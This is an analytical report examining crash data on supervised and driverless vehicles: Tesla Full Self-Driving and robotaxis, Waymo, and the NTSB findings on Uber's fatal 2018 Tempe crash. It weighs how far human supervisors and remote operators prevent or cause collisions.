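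Tesla therefore also compares the two groups on the same class of road. With the software on, major collisions were 69% less frequent on arterial roads, 50% less frequent on urban collector roads and 40% less frequent on local streets. Taxis spend much of their time on collector roads and local streets, where the reductions are smaller. Even a 40% reduction would be a large improvement if the software caused it.

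Tesla does not adjust its figures for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the manoeuvre. It presents its results to European regulators as associations, "not as causal estimates from a randomized experiment", and acknowledges that drivers' choices about when to use the software may affect them. But on its public page, it calls the improvement "clear and undeniable". Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, dismisses an earlier edition of the public report as marketing.

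Tesla reports results from tests on fixed routes in six European cities, sorted by weather and time of day. It reports no safety-critical events in more than 230,000 encounters with features such as traffic lights and crosswalks, but acknowledges that such structured tests are not the same as data from a whole fleet. Tesla's engineering fleet also drove 793,000 miles with the software in eight European countries without a collision that Tesla blamed on it. At the rate for manually driven Teslas in North America, only about 0.4 major collisions would be expected over that distance, so the absence of any is weak evidence that the software is safe.

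Early results from European customers are more informative. EVwire (2026) reports Tesla's figures for April to July 2026 in five countries. Cars using the software had no collisions in 26 million highway miles, while manually driven Teslas had 88 in 267 million. At the manual rate, the cars using the software would have had eight or nine collisions, so the difference is unlikely to be luck. But these customers had used the software for less than four months and may become more distracted as they get used to it. Two of the three groups of Volvo drivers filmed by IIHS were least distracted when Level 2 was new to them. The highway comparison is also weakened, as in the North American data, because drivers chose when to use the software.

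No independent study has adjusted Full Self-Driving's record for all of these factors. The closest precedent is Goodall's 2024 analysis of Autopilot, which Cicchino summarises. Goodall adjusted Tesla's figures for the amount of freeway driving and found that crash rates with and without Autopilot were closer together than Tesla had reported. Researchers would need the miles and crashes behind Tesla's totals to do the same properly for Full Self-Driving, and Tesla keeps those secret.

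### The federal crash file

The main public alternative is a file kept by NHTSA. Since 2021 its Standing General Order has required named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes in which a Level 2 system or an automated driving system was on within the previous 30 seconds. NHTSA relaxed the order in 2025, with effect from 16 June. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* and NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) set out the current requirements:

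| Result of the crash | Level 2 system | Automated driving system |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| Vehicle towed away, with none of the above | No report | Report within five days |
| Other property damage | No report | Monthly report if damage probably exceeds $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the automated car hit something |

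Until June 2025, companies had to report Level 2 crashes in which a vehicle was towed away, and they had one day to report the most serious cases. They now have five. Roach (2026), in *Supporting Statements Part A*, explains that the one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff available at weekends, while NHTSA often did not follow up for several days. Extending the deadline therefore seems a sensible way to save staff time. Dropping the towing requirement caused a bigger problem for researchers, because Level 2 counts from before and after the change are no longer comparable.

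If a supervised taxi running at Level 2 dents another car, its maker does not have to report it, but the company may have to report the same dent if the taxi has an automated driving system. A simple count of reported crashes would therefore favour the Level 2 service.

NHTSA adds new reports to its public files every month. In May 2026 the agency estimated that it would receive about 3,704 reports of Level 2 crashes a year, and said this was consistent with the number coming in. That is hard to reconcile with *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026), which counts nearly 4,000 Tesla crashes over all the years of reporting and puts Tesla's share of the industry's reports at about 85%. NHTSA had originally described its estimate as high, and several reports can concern the same crash, but neither fact obviously explains so large a gap.

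*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), by a critic of Tesla, has the most recent figures. It counts in the federal file 950 Tesla crashes with airbag deployments from January to September 2026. Of these, 536 were on highways, up 160% on a year earlier, and 414 were on other roads, up 186%.

These totals don't support the title's comparison with human drivers. They show rapid growth in crashes, but Tesla owners were also using the software much more. Motorhead argues that crashes grew faster than miles, and notes that the share of driving done off highways rose from 36% to 42%. If highways are three times safer than other roads, that shift would raise the overall crash rate by about 7% even if the software and its supervisors stayed the same.

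The federal file allows a rough check on Tesla's five-second rule. Critics object that a driver might take over from a failing system, crash eight seconds later and have the crash counted as manual. NHTSA uses a 30-second window to account for the handover and confusion about who is driving. If Tesla's shorter window left out many crashes, the federal count should be much higher than Tesla's.

The five-second rule seems to distort Tesla's claim much less than the use of towed vehicles does. According to Drive Tesla Canada, customers used Full Self-Driving for an average of more than 20 million miles a day in early 2026. At that rate, they drove about 5.5 billion miles with it from January to September, or 5.7 million for each of the 950 airbag crashes. That is close to Tesla's own figure of 5.3 million, though the comparison is rough because the federal count includes Autopilot crashes and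 some of the miles were outside the US. A small effect from the rule would make sense, since a driver who takes over to avoid a collision usually either avoids it or crashes within a few seconds.

NHTSA does not require companies to report how many vehicles they have or how far those vehicles travel, so a more exact comparison needs mileage data from another source. The senators and others have asked the agency to require these figures, but it considers its crash-reporting order an early-warning system for defects, not a way to rank technologies. It can ask for mileage when it investigates a particular company.

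Manufacturers also differ in how reliably they learn of crashes. A Tesla can send data automatically, whereas another maker may hear of a crash only if the owner complains. Tesla's large share of the reports therefore partly reflects better data collection, along with heavy use of its software. Ranking manufacturers by total reports would penalise those that collect more data on their crashes.

Redaction limits what researchers can learn from each crash. A company can ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the car was operating in conditions the system was designed for, and the written account of the crash. Lambert found that Tesla withholds the written account in 99.9% of its reports, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none. Readers might learn from that account whether the driver tried to take over, and when. Location, month, speed and some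 other details remain public, and Lambert uses them to match reports to local news stories about fatal crashes.

Crash counts from news coverage have the same weakness. *Characteristics of media-reported road traffic crashes involving low-level automated vehicles in China* compares 4,669 crashes involving cars with low-level automation to about 325,000 other crashes from 2015 to August 2025. Distracted driving featured in 28.7% of the crashes involving low-level automation and 9.8% of the others. The difference fits the evidence on attention, but journalists may be more likely to ask about distraction when a car was steering itself.

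### Selection by takeover

Even with complete reports and exact mileage, a simple comparison of crash rates would favour the software because drivers choose when to use it. Carrier Management cites research showing that many avoid driver assistance in complicated traffic. A driver might let the car cruise along an arterial road and then take over for a left turn across oncoming traffic, so the software's record would include only the easier part of the trip.

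An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that cars crash once every 4 million miles in easy conditions and once every million in hard ones, whether or not the software is on. Suppose also that 90% of the miles driven with the software are in easy conditions, compared with half of the miles driven manually. Cars would then average 3.1 million miles between crashes with the software on and 1.6 million with it off. The software would appear to cut the crash rate by almost half even though it had no effect.

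Sorting roads into classes removes only part of this bias, because every class includes both quiet stretches and difficult junctions. Selection as strong as in the example could explain all of Tesla's 1.7-fold advantage on local streets, but only part of its 3.2-fold advantage on arterial roads. The software may well bring a real benefit there, unless drivers are even more selective or the two groups of drivers differ in other ways.

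Crash statistics also omit the crashes that drivers prevent. If the software fails to detect a pedestrian and the driver brakes in time, there is no collision to report, and the miles before the takeover still count as safe driving with the software on. Former Tesla employees who labelled video from customers' cars told Reuters they had seen drivers take over at the last second when the software missed people in crosswalks. Reuters did not see the videos, and clips chosen for review cannot show how common such failures are.

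Two supervised cars can have the same crash rate even if one depends far more on its driver. Under the earlier formula, a supervised car crashes once every M/(1 − c) miles. One major collision every 5.3 million miles could therefore come from software that makes a dangerous mistake every 53,000 miles and drivers who catch 99% of them, or from software that makes one every 530,000 miles and drivers who catch 90%.

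NHTSA has declined to require companies to report near misses because of the extra work involved. Tesla tracks interventions itself. Former employees said two large screens in its Utah office displayed the miles between interventions, a figure that one said went up and down "like the stock market". Like other disengagement counts, those numbers don't directly give c.

Selection by takeover matters less to a private owner deciding whether to buy the software, because that owner will also choose when to use it, and avoiding difficult places is part of using it well. A taxi driver has less choice, because the streets depend on where passengers want to go. Tesla told California's regulator that almost all of its rides there used Full Self-Driving at some point. Unless the driver takes over for the difficult parts, the taxi will use the software in conditions that many private owners avoid.

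Tesla could remove most of this bias by comparing the total crash rate of owners who have Full Self-Driving, with the software on or off, with that of similar owners who don't have it. A crash would then count the same whether the driver had taken over five seconds or an hour earlier. Cicchino used this approach for Nissan and BMW, whose drivers probably used the systems too little for a modest effect to show. Many Tesla owners use Full Self-Driving far more, so a benefit or harm would be much easier to detect.

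## The safety record of taxi services with a human supervisor

A company that runs supervised taxis knows how far each car drives and when the human takes over. Researchers could use these records to answer questions that they can't answer from crash files for private cars, but companies publish only parts of their records.

### Tesla's Bay Area rides

At the end of October 2025, Tesla told California's regulator that it had completed more than 40,000 rides in the state since July and had reported three events to NHTSA. In one, a passenger opened a door into the path of a cyclist. In the other two, another vehicle hit the taxi from behind as the taxi slowed, once for a yellow light and once for the car ahead. Tesla blamed none of the three events on the software, and said it had received no notice of any significant incident, including any with injuries or major damage.

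NHTSA requires a report of a rear-end collision involving a Level 2 car only if the collision is serious. Either Tesla reported more than it had to, or it counts fewer incidents as significant than the term suggests.

The filing does not give the miles driven, the number of takeovers or the number of near misses. If the average ride was eight miles, which is only a guess, the cars covered about 320,000 miles with passengers. Software that makes a dangerous mistake every 50,000 miles, as in the invented example, would have made about six over that distance. Drivers who catch 85% of such mistakes would still have more than a one in three chance of catching all six, so we can't tell from the record whether the supervisors were excellent or mediocre.

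More than a year later, little new information is available. Tesla (2026) described its driver training again in a February filing but gave no new count of rides or crashes. Every Bay Area car still has a driver, which Clubic's *Tesla repousse la conduite autonome non supervisée à 2027* attributes to Tesla's reluctance to share data with the state's motor vehicle department. Tesla's October 2026 robotaxi safety report covers only cars with no employee on board, so it leaves out the Bay Area.

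### A driver asleep at the wheel

In November 2025 a passenger posted a video of a Bay Area driver slumped forward in his seat as the car approached an intersection. The Daily Dot's *Rider says Tesla robotaxi says “safety driver” fell asleep repeatedly* describes the car's alert waking him. According to Carscoops, the passenger said the driver fell asleep at least three times during the ride, and that he reported it through the app but got no reply.

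This was one driver on one ride, and apart from the video, the details come from the passenger. But the ride apparently ended safely, so a count like Tesla's would include it as an ordinary completed trip. The driver monitoring did wake him. If he fell asleep three times without triggering the software's lockout, he must have woken soon enough each time to avoid it, much like the volunteers in the IIHS study who learned to respond before the warnings escalated.

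Tesla requires its drivers to pass classroom and behind-the-wheel training before they carry passengers, and routinely audits them afterwards. It has not told the regulator how long the training lasts, what the auditors check, how many drivers fail or how long a shift is. The kind of audit matters because almost anyone can stay awake for an hour with an inspector in the car, while a weekly review of camera warnings would probably have identified this driver.

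### Ride-hailing drivers who use their own Teslas

No such audits cover Uber and Lyft drivers who switch on Full Self-Driving in their own cars. Reuters reported in October 2024 on 11 ride-hailing drivers who used the software at work, some of whom said it reduced their stress and let them work longer hours. In April of that year, one such car was carrying an Uber passenger through suburban Las Vegas at 46 mph when the software failed to react to an SUV crossing its path. The driver took over at the last moment and turned a direct hit into a glancing one. He and the passenger had minor injuries, and the car was a write-off.

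The formula used so far counts a takeover that comes too late to prevent a crash as a failure to catch the mistake. But a late takeover can still make the crash less severe, so supervisors may do more good than the share of mistakes caught implies.

Drivers have continued the practice since then. Tesla argued in its October 2025 filing that the software would bring a larger benefit per car in ride-hailing than in private use, because ride-hailing drivers cover more miles. By the same reasoning, any harm per car would also be larger. If the software lets a tired driver work three more hours, the driver probably supervises worst during those hours. No public crash figures separate rides with the software on from other Uber and Lyft rides, so the Las Vegas crash is only anecdotal evidence.

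### Seventeen crashes in Austin

The record from Austin is much more detailed, because NHTSA's reporting rules are stricter for automated driving systems and because in May 2026 Tesla stopped withholding its written accounts of these crashes. *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* (Alvarez, 2026) lists all 17 crashes from those months. Each car had a safety monitor on board.

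| Main cause | Crashes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Another road user | 8 | SUVs and a truck ran into the back of the taxi; a turning bus scraped its side |
| The taxi on its own software | 7 | The taxi reversed into a pole, hit a chain across a car park entrance and clipped a parked tow truck |
| A remote operator | 2 | The operator drove the taxi into a fence and into a construction barricade |

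The crashes were mild, with an average speed of 5.9 mph. Alvarez mentions one injury, to a monitor who felt minor pain after an SUV hit the car from behind. Electrek also reports a minor injury in the fence crash.

In two of the seven software cases, a human driver might have done no better. In one, a dog ran into an intersection as the taxi approached at 27 mph. In the other, uneven pavement punctured a tyre, and the car then touched a kerb while pulling over. In the remaining five, the software seems to have misjudged the space around the car, and the monitor didn't prevent any of them. Four of those five happened at 6 mph or less, when a switch that stops the car should be most useful.

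The monitor's position may explain some of these misses. The taxi clipped the tow truck with its left mirror, on the opposite side from the front passenger seat, and hit the pole with its rear. A driver would have had mirrors adjusted for their seat. The chain would have been in front of the monitor, but it was thin, and the software was no better at detecting it. A Tesla in Dallas hit another chain in May 2026, and Waymo once recalled more than 1,200 cars because of crashes into chains, gates and similar barriers, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*.

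The list leaves out any collisions that the monitors prevented with the stop switch, so it can't be used to calculate c. It also leaves out near misses. Within weeks of the launch, NHTSA contacted Tesla about videos of its taxis braking suddenly and driving on the wrong side of the road, but none of the 17 crashes resembles those episodes.

### When the remote operator is driving

In July 2025 one of the Austin cars stopped at the side of a street and did not start moving again, so the monitor asked for help. A remote operator took control, accelerated, turned left across the street, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026 another monitor asked for help with navigation, and the remote operator drove straight ahead into a temporary barricade at 9 mph. Neither car had passengers.

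News reports disagree about where the monitors were sitting. *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators* (O'Kane, 2026) places them behind the wheel. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* does too, but it relies on O'Kane's article. The crash descriptions that Alvarez published mention a monitor but not where the monitor sat.

The monitors in these crashes were much more likely to be in the front passenger seat. Electrek (2025) reports that Austin's monitors sat there, and Tesla put them behind the wheel only on routes that used highways. The crashes also suggest this, because a monitor in the driver's seat could have driven the stuck car away instead of calling for help.

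In both cases, the monitor was in effect supervising another human. At 8 mph a car covers about 12 feet a second, so the first monitor may have had only a second or two to realise that the operator was going to hit the fence. Someone who has just asked an expert for help has good reason to trust them, as the Swedish drivers trusted their Volvo.

These crashes have continued since Tesla began removing its monitors. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes a car stuck on a dead-end road in May 2026. The remote operator drove it onto a grassy slope and hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph. Motorhead counts five crashes by the end of September in which a remote operator was driving. In two of them, Tesla did not mark a remote operator in the field that identifies the driver, so a search of the federal file by that field alone would have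 missed them.

By definition, every remote intervention in a crash report ended in a collision, although Electrek finds this telling. Tesla does not publish how often its remote operators drive, so nobody outside the company can tell whether five crashes came from fifty such drives or fifty thousand. Tesla also calls in remote operators when the software is stuck, so they get the hard cases.

Samaa TV reports that Tesla told lawmakers its remote operators may drive only below 10 mph, a limit that reduces the harm they can do. Waymo's remote staff have less control, because they advise the software and it can reject their advice. Waymo also has a tool that lets staff move a stuck car forward at 2 mph, but it told a US senator in February 2026 that it had never used the tool outside training. Motorhead found no crash with a remote driver in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox. Tesla's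 practice therefore seems to add a source of crashes that its rivals have largely avoided, though the rivals' cars may wait longer for help.

### One crash every 55,000 miles?

The best-known crash rate for Tesla's Robotaxis in Austin comes from Jacobs, in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*. Jacobs reports nine crashes in roughly 500,000 miles between July and November 2025, or one every 55,000 miles, compared with one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles for US drivers. Fortune (2026) later reported 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000, and concluded that the taxis crashed about eight times as often as humans.

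The comparison exaggerates the difference because police records omit many human drivers' crashes. Few drivers call the police after touching a kerb at 2 mph, but Tesla reported that kind of contact. Tesla cites NHTSA estimates that 60% of crashes with only property damage, and 32% of those with injuries, go unreported. Jacobs allows for this by using a figure of one crash every 200,000 miles, and Fortune also gives Tesla's figure of one minor collision every 229,000 miles for the average driver. At these rates, human drivers would have had three or four crashes in 800,000 miles, compared with the taxis' 14.

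That comparison is still unfair if the human figure leaves out minor contacts, such as those with kerbs and chains. As a rough correction, we can subtract the six contacts with a kerb, a pole, a chain, a trailer hitch and a dog from the 14. That leaves eight crashes, or one every 100,000 miles, a little over twice the human rate. Several of the eight were the fault of other drivers, but those crashes belong in the comparison because other drivers also run into human-driven cars.

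Waymo is a better benchmark because, like Tesla, it has to report minor contacts. ArenaEV counts 1,267 Waymo crashes over 125 million driverless miles, or one every 99,000 miles. Tesla's taxis, with a monitor on board, crashed about 1.7 times as often as Waymo's did without one. Most of Waymo's crashes date from before NHTSA relaxed its reporting rules in June 2025, which should, if anything, make Waymo's rate look worse.

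But 14 crashes are few enough for luck to matter. If crashes happen at random, the 95% range for Tesla's true rate runs from about one every 34,000 miles to one every 105,000. Waymo's rate is just inside that range. So the evidence suggests that Tesla's monitored taxis had minor crashes more often than Waymo's cars or ordinary drivers, probably about twice as often, but it doesn't support the claim that they had them eight times as often.

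### Simulating what would have happened without the human

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) is the most serious attempt to estimate how many crashes supervisors prevent. It covers 6.1 million miles of driving around Phoenix, Arizona, nearly all of them in 2019 with a trained safety operator at the wheel.

The car recorded the positions and movements of everything it detected nearby, so each time an operator took over, Waymo could rerun the scene in a simulator from that moment with the software still driving. When the simulated car's behaviour would have changed what other people did, Waymo used a model of human behaviour to predict their responses. If the simulated car touched anything, the researchers counted a collision that the operator had prevented.

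The cars had 18 actual contacts, and the simulator predicted 29 more without the operators. On these figures, Waymo's cars touched something every 340,000 miles with operators and would have done so every 130,000 miles without them, so the operators prevented 29 of 47 contacts, or about 62%. This percentage is not a direct estimate of c, because nearly all of the 47 contacts involved a mistake by another road user, and an operator can do little about a car coming from behind. Operators probably caught a larger share of the software's own mistakes.

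The method's weak point is its reliance on simulated people. If the software would have pulled out in front of a van, the simulated outcome depends on how quickly the simulated van driver brakes. If simulated drivers react faster than real ones, the software looks safer than it is and the operator looks less useful. Detection errors could have the same effect. A simulator that relies on the car's record of the scene may leave out a cyclist whom the sensors missed, even though that cyclist may be why the operator took over. Waymo also had a commercial interest in the result, and outsiders could not rerun the simulations.

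The simulation method can now be checked against real driving. It implied a contact every 130,000 miles without an operator, and Waymo later reported a crash every 99,000 miles for its driverless cars. The two figures are close, considering that the later one includes San Francisco and Los Angeles, newer software and somewhat different rules about what counts. At the very least, the simulator doesn't seem to have missed a large number of crashes.

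Raw disengagement counts cannot replace this work. Suppose a fleet's operators take over 1,000 times in a million miles. Simulation shows that 20 of those takeovers prevented a crash, and the operators miss five other mistakes, so they catch 20 of 25 and c is 0.80. After the company tells them to be more cautious, they take over 2,000 times and catch 21 of the 25 mistakes, which raises c to 0.84. The raw count makes the software look twice as bad, although it has not changed and the operators have improved slightly.

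Tesla could apply Waymo's method to its Bay Area rides, since its cars also have cameras and it already tracks interventions. Replaying even a small sample of takeovers, and publishing the results with the assumptions made about other drivers, would be more useful than publishing another count of rides.

### After the human leaves the car

When a company removes its supervisors, we can also compare the same service before and after. Waymo has by far the longest driverless record. Over about 271 million miles in five areas up to June 2026, it reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same places, and 82% fewer in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle. These comparisons include crashes regardless of who was at fault (Waymo, 2026).

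Those percentages come from Waymo, but the underlying data are unusually open. IIHS notes in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* that Waymo voluntarily discloses its driverless mileage. IIHS had to adjust for differences between what robotaxi companies and human drivers report, and still found that Waymo's cars crashed less often.

This shows that a taxi can be safe without a supervisor, but it doesn't show that the supervisors were useless. Waymo removed them only when it thought its software was ready, so its driverless cars ran on better software than the cars in the 2020 study.

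Tesla's driverless record is much shorter. According to Motorhead, Tesla taxis without a monitor had 24 crashes in nearly 2 million miles by the end of September, or about one every 80,000 miles. That is slightly better than one every 57,000 miles with monitors, though the difference could easily be chance.

On the available figures, Tesla's driverless cars crashed about half as often per mile in August and September as they had before. They had driven only 380,000 miles by 22 July, so they crashed roughly once every 40,000 to 50,000 miles up to the end of that month. Over the next two months, they crashed roughly once every 100,000 miles. Motorhead argues that the driverless record is getting worse, because crashes rose from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September, but the fleet was growing faster than the number of crashes.

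The driverless cars also do easier driving than most taxis. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* gives a median pre-crash speed of 1 mph across all 43 of Tesla's robotaxi reports, and none of those crashes happened on a highway. By contrast, Tesla's test drivers had four crashes in September 2026 in Cybercabs fitted with steering wheels, including one at 53 mph and two that caused injuries. The test cars were also using highways, so these crashes do not show that having a human at the wheel made the cars more dangerous. Tesla has withheld its written accounts of the four crashes, so it is unclear what the drivers did.

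### What a record of zero can show

In July 2026 Tesla's head of AI told investors that its driverless taxis had covered 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). The federal file lists six driverless crashes in May and June alone, so the claim depends on what Tesla counts as "notable". Even if we accept Tesla's definition, the distance was too short to prove much.

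If a fleet has one notable crash every B miles on average, the chance of having none in N miles is e^(−N/B). That chance falls to 5% when N is about three times B, so after N miles without a notable crash, we can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is no worse than one every N/3 miles. For 380,000 miles, that is one every 127,000 miles. Live in the Future, a website that ran a similar test, calculated that an average human driver would have had about a 35% chance of driving the same distance without a notable crash.

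Tesla's record is now much longer. Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* describes the company's figures for 3.1 million driverless miles up to 18 October 2026. Tesla reports zero for each of three kinds of collision and estimates how many human drivers would have caused over the same distance. The last column applies the formula to those estimates:

| Kind of collision | Expected from human drivers | Chance that humans would also have had none |
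|---|---|---|
| Someone injured | 9.1 | About 1 in 9,000 |
| Airbag deployed | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| Pedestrian or cyclist hit | 0.52 | 59% |

The absence of collisions with pedestrians or cyclists is almost no evidence of safety, since human drivers would probably have hit none either. The airbag result is fairly strong evidence. The injury result looks strongest, but Tesla counts only injuries in collisions where the robotaxi made the first contact. It leaves out, for example, a crash in which another vehicle pushed an SUV into a stopped robotaxi and someone in the SUV went to hospital. Excluding such crashes is reasonable if the human estimate does too, but would otherwise bias the comparison in the robotaxis' favor.

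Another case is harder to reconcile with zero injuries. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reproduces a federal report from Dallas in September 2026. The car drove over a pothole at about 29 mph near roadworks, and one of the two riders later claimed to have sought medical care. Tesla may doubt the claim or not regard hitting a pothole as a collision. If this case counts, the total is no longer zero, though one injury would still be far below 9.1.

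Tesla's record is also too short to show how its cars compare with Waymo's. Waymo's published reduction implies about 78 airbag crashes in 271 million miles, or one every 3.5 million. A fleet that safe would have about a 40% chance of having none in 3.1 million miles, and a fleet with three times the crash rate would still have a 7% chance. In December 2026 Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles. That many driverless miles would narrow the range of plausible crash rates considerably, but Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Tesla didn't say whether the total includes supervised driving. It may well, because the fleet had covered only 3.6 million driverless miles by late October and would have had to more than double its weekly mileage to reach 10 million by the time of the announcement.

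Crash counts leave out dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash. In October 2026 NHTSA began evaluating a petition which alleges that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) lists no crashes or injuries, only the petition and three videos from social media. A supervisor who noticed the signs could have slowed the car, but neither the speeding nor the correction would have appeared in the crash record.

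The same arithmetic limits what we can learn from removing the monitors. Suppose the monitors had been preventing one serious crash every two million miles. Without them, we would expect one or two such crashes over the 3.1 million driverless miles, but there would still be about a one in five chance of seeing none.

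## Crash investigations

Investigators can often find out what the supervisor was doing in the seconds before a crash, because many cars record their speed, what their sensors detected and sometimes where the driver was looking. Crash counts seldom include this information. In the US, the most detailed reports come from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that looks for the causes of crashes and recommends changes but does not assign legal fault. NHTSA investigates whether a vehicle has a defect that calls for a recall.

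### Six seconds in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars hit and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 running Uber's own automated driving system, with a safety operator in the driver's seat. It had no passengers, because Uber had stopped giving rides in its test cars four months earlier. It was almost 10 p.m., and the road was dry and lit by street lamps. The woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk.

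The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) combines the car's sensor data with video of the operator. (Lidar is a sensor that measures distance with laser light.)

| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives at 44 mph | Looks down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian; software classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
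| 5.2 | Lidar detects her; software changes this to an unknown, stationary object | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "unknown object" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Changes to "bicycle" | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Changes to "unknown object", partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Changes to "bicycle", now fully in the car's path; recognises an emergency and holds off braking for one second | Looks up about a second before impact |
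| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Switches off because the operator has turned the wheel | Starts to steer left |
| 0 | Car hits the pedestrian at 39 mph | Brakes 0.7 seconds later |

The sensors detected the pedestrian early enough, but the software couldn't correctly predict her path. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. Uber also hadn't designed it to account for people crossing the road outside a crosswalk.

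Uber deliberately built in the one-second delay before braking because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. During the delay, the software checked the hazard and the operator had a chance to take over. But the software didn't alert her when the delay began, so Uber was relying on her to notice an emergency that the software had already detected. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. If hard braking could only make the impact less severe, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gently.

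The operator looked down towards the console for 34% of the time the car was moving. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, about 23 minutes before the crash on the same stretch of road. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but it had recorded no input from her around that time. Records from a video service showed that her phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip.

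When she looked up, the car was about 60 feet from the pedestrian and needed about 65 feet to stop, even with the hardest possible braking and no reaction time. According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. That seems right, but it is less certain given the Swedish track experiment, in which many drivers who were watching the road still hit the object. Uber's operator had also completed this route 73 times with the software driving, so even if she had been watching, she might have waited for the car to brake.

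### One operator instead of two

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to sit behind the wheel and one to record unusual events on a laptop from the passenger seat. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording easier and gave both jobs to the person at the wheel, which let the company run more cars. The NTSB criticised the change for removing a second person who might have spotted a hazard, and for giving the remaining operator a reason to look away from the road. It also said the second person had reminded the operator what the job required.

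Uber could also have caught the phone use through the cameras facing the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a problem. In the 11 months to February 2018, these checks identified 18 operators who had broken the company's ban on phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash. Uber had rewarded her for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

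A lack of training doesn't explain the Tempe crash. Uber's operators had at least three weeks of training, including practice on a closed course with motorised dummies that stepped into the road. Uber taught them to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, but nobody was checking that the operator in Tempe followed her training.

Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever its software was driving, because the two systems' radars interfered with each other and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's walk. With its standard system on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course and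 found that the same car model either missed the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. The Volvo's standard emergency braking might therefore have saved the pedestrian, even with the operator looking at her phone.

Uber's self-driving division had no safety department and no formal safety plan. Its head of operations also served as safety manager but had no experience in safety management.

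In 2018, an Uber test vehicle operating in automated mode struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the software because she was distracted by her phone. It also faulted Uber for poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and a lack of adequate measures against automation complacency, "all a consequence of its inadequate safety culture". Other contributing factors were the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Prosecutors later charged the operator.

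When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. It now limited operators to four hours per shift in the driver's seat. A new camera system alerted the operator and sent a report to a supervisor if the operator looked away for several seconds.

### Hazards in plain view

NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Autopilot covers hundreds of crashes involving private drivers and a Level 2 system already on sale, whereas the Tempe crash involved one operator and an unfinished system. NHTSA opened the investigation in August 2021 after Teslas using Autopilot hit stopped emergency vehicles. In June 2022, NHTSA expanded the investigation, known as EA22-002, to examine whether Autopilot was "undermining the effectiveness of the driver's supervision".

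NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) summarises its review of 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. In 211 of these, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. Thirteen of those 211 crashes killed a total of 14 people.

For 109 of the frontal crashes, NHTSA had enough data to measure how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard before impact:

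| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

NHTSA was also able to determine how the driver responded in 135 crashes. In 82% of them, the driver either didn't brake or started braking less than a second before impact. The same was true of steering in 78%.

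These measurements suggest that most of the drivers had time to intervene but didn't use it. At 70 mph, a car that brakes hard needs about 70 metres to stop, a distance it covers in 2.2 seconds at full speed. If the hazard is visible for five seconds, the driver therefore has 2.8 seconds to start braking, which is longer than the average Level 2 takeover time of 2.14 seconds in the experiments described earlier. If the hazard is visible for only three seconds, the driver has 0.8 seconds and would probably have to swerve. NHTSA's case is strong for the 59 crashes in the top two rows of the table but weaker for the 42 in the third, where the outcome depends more on speed.

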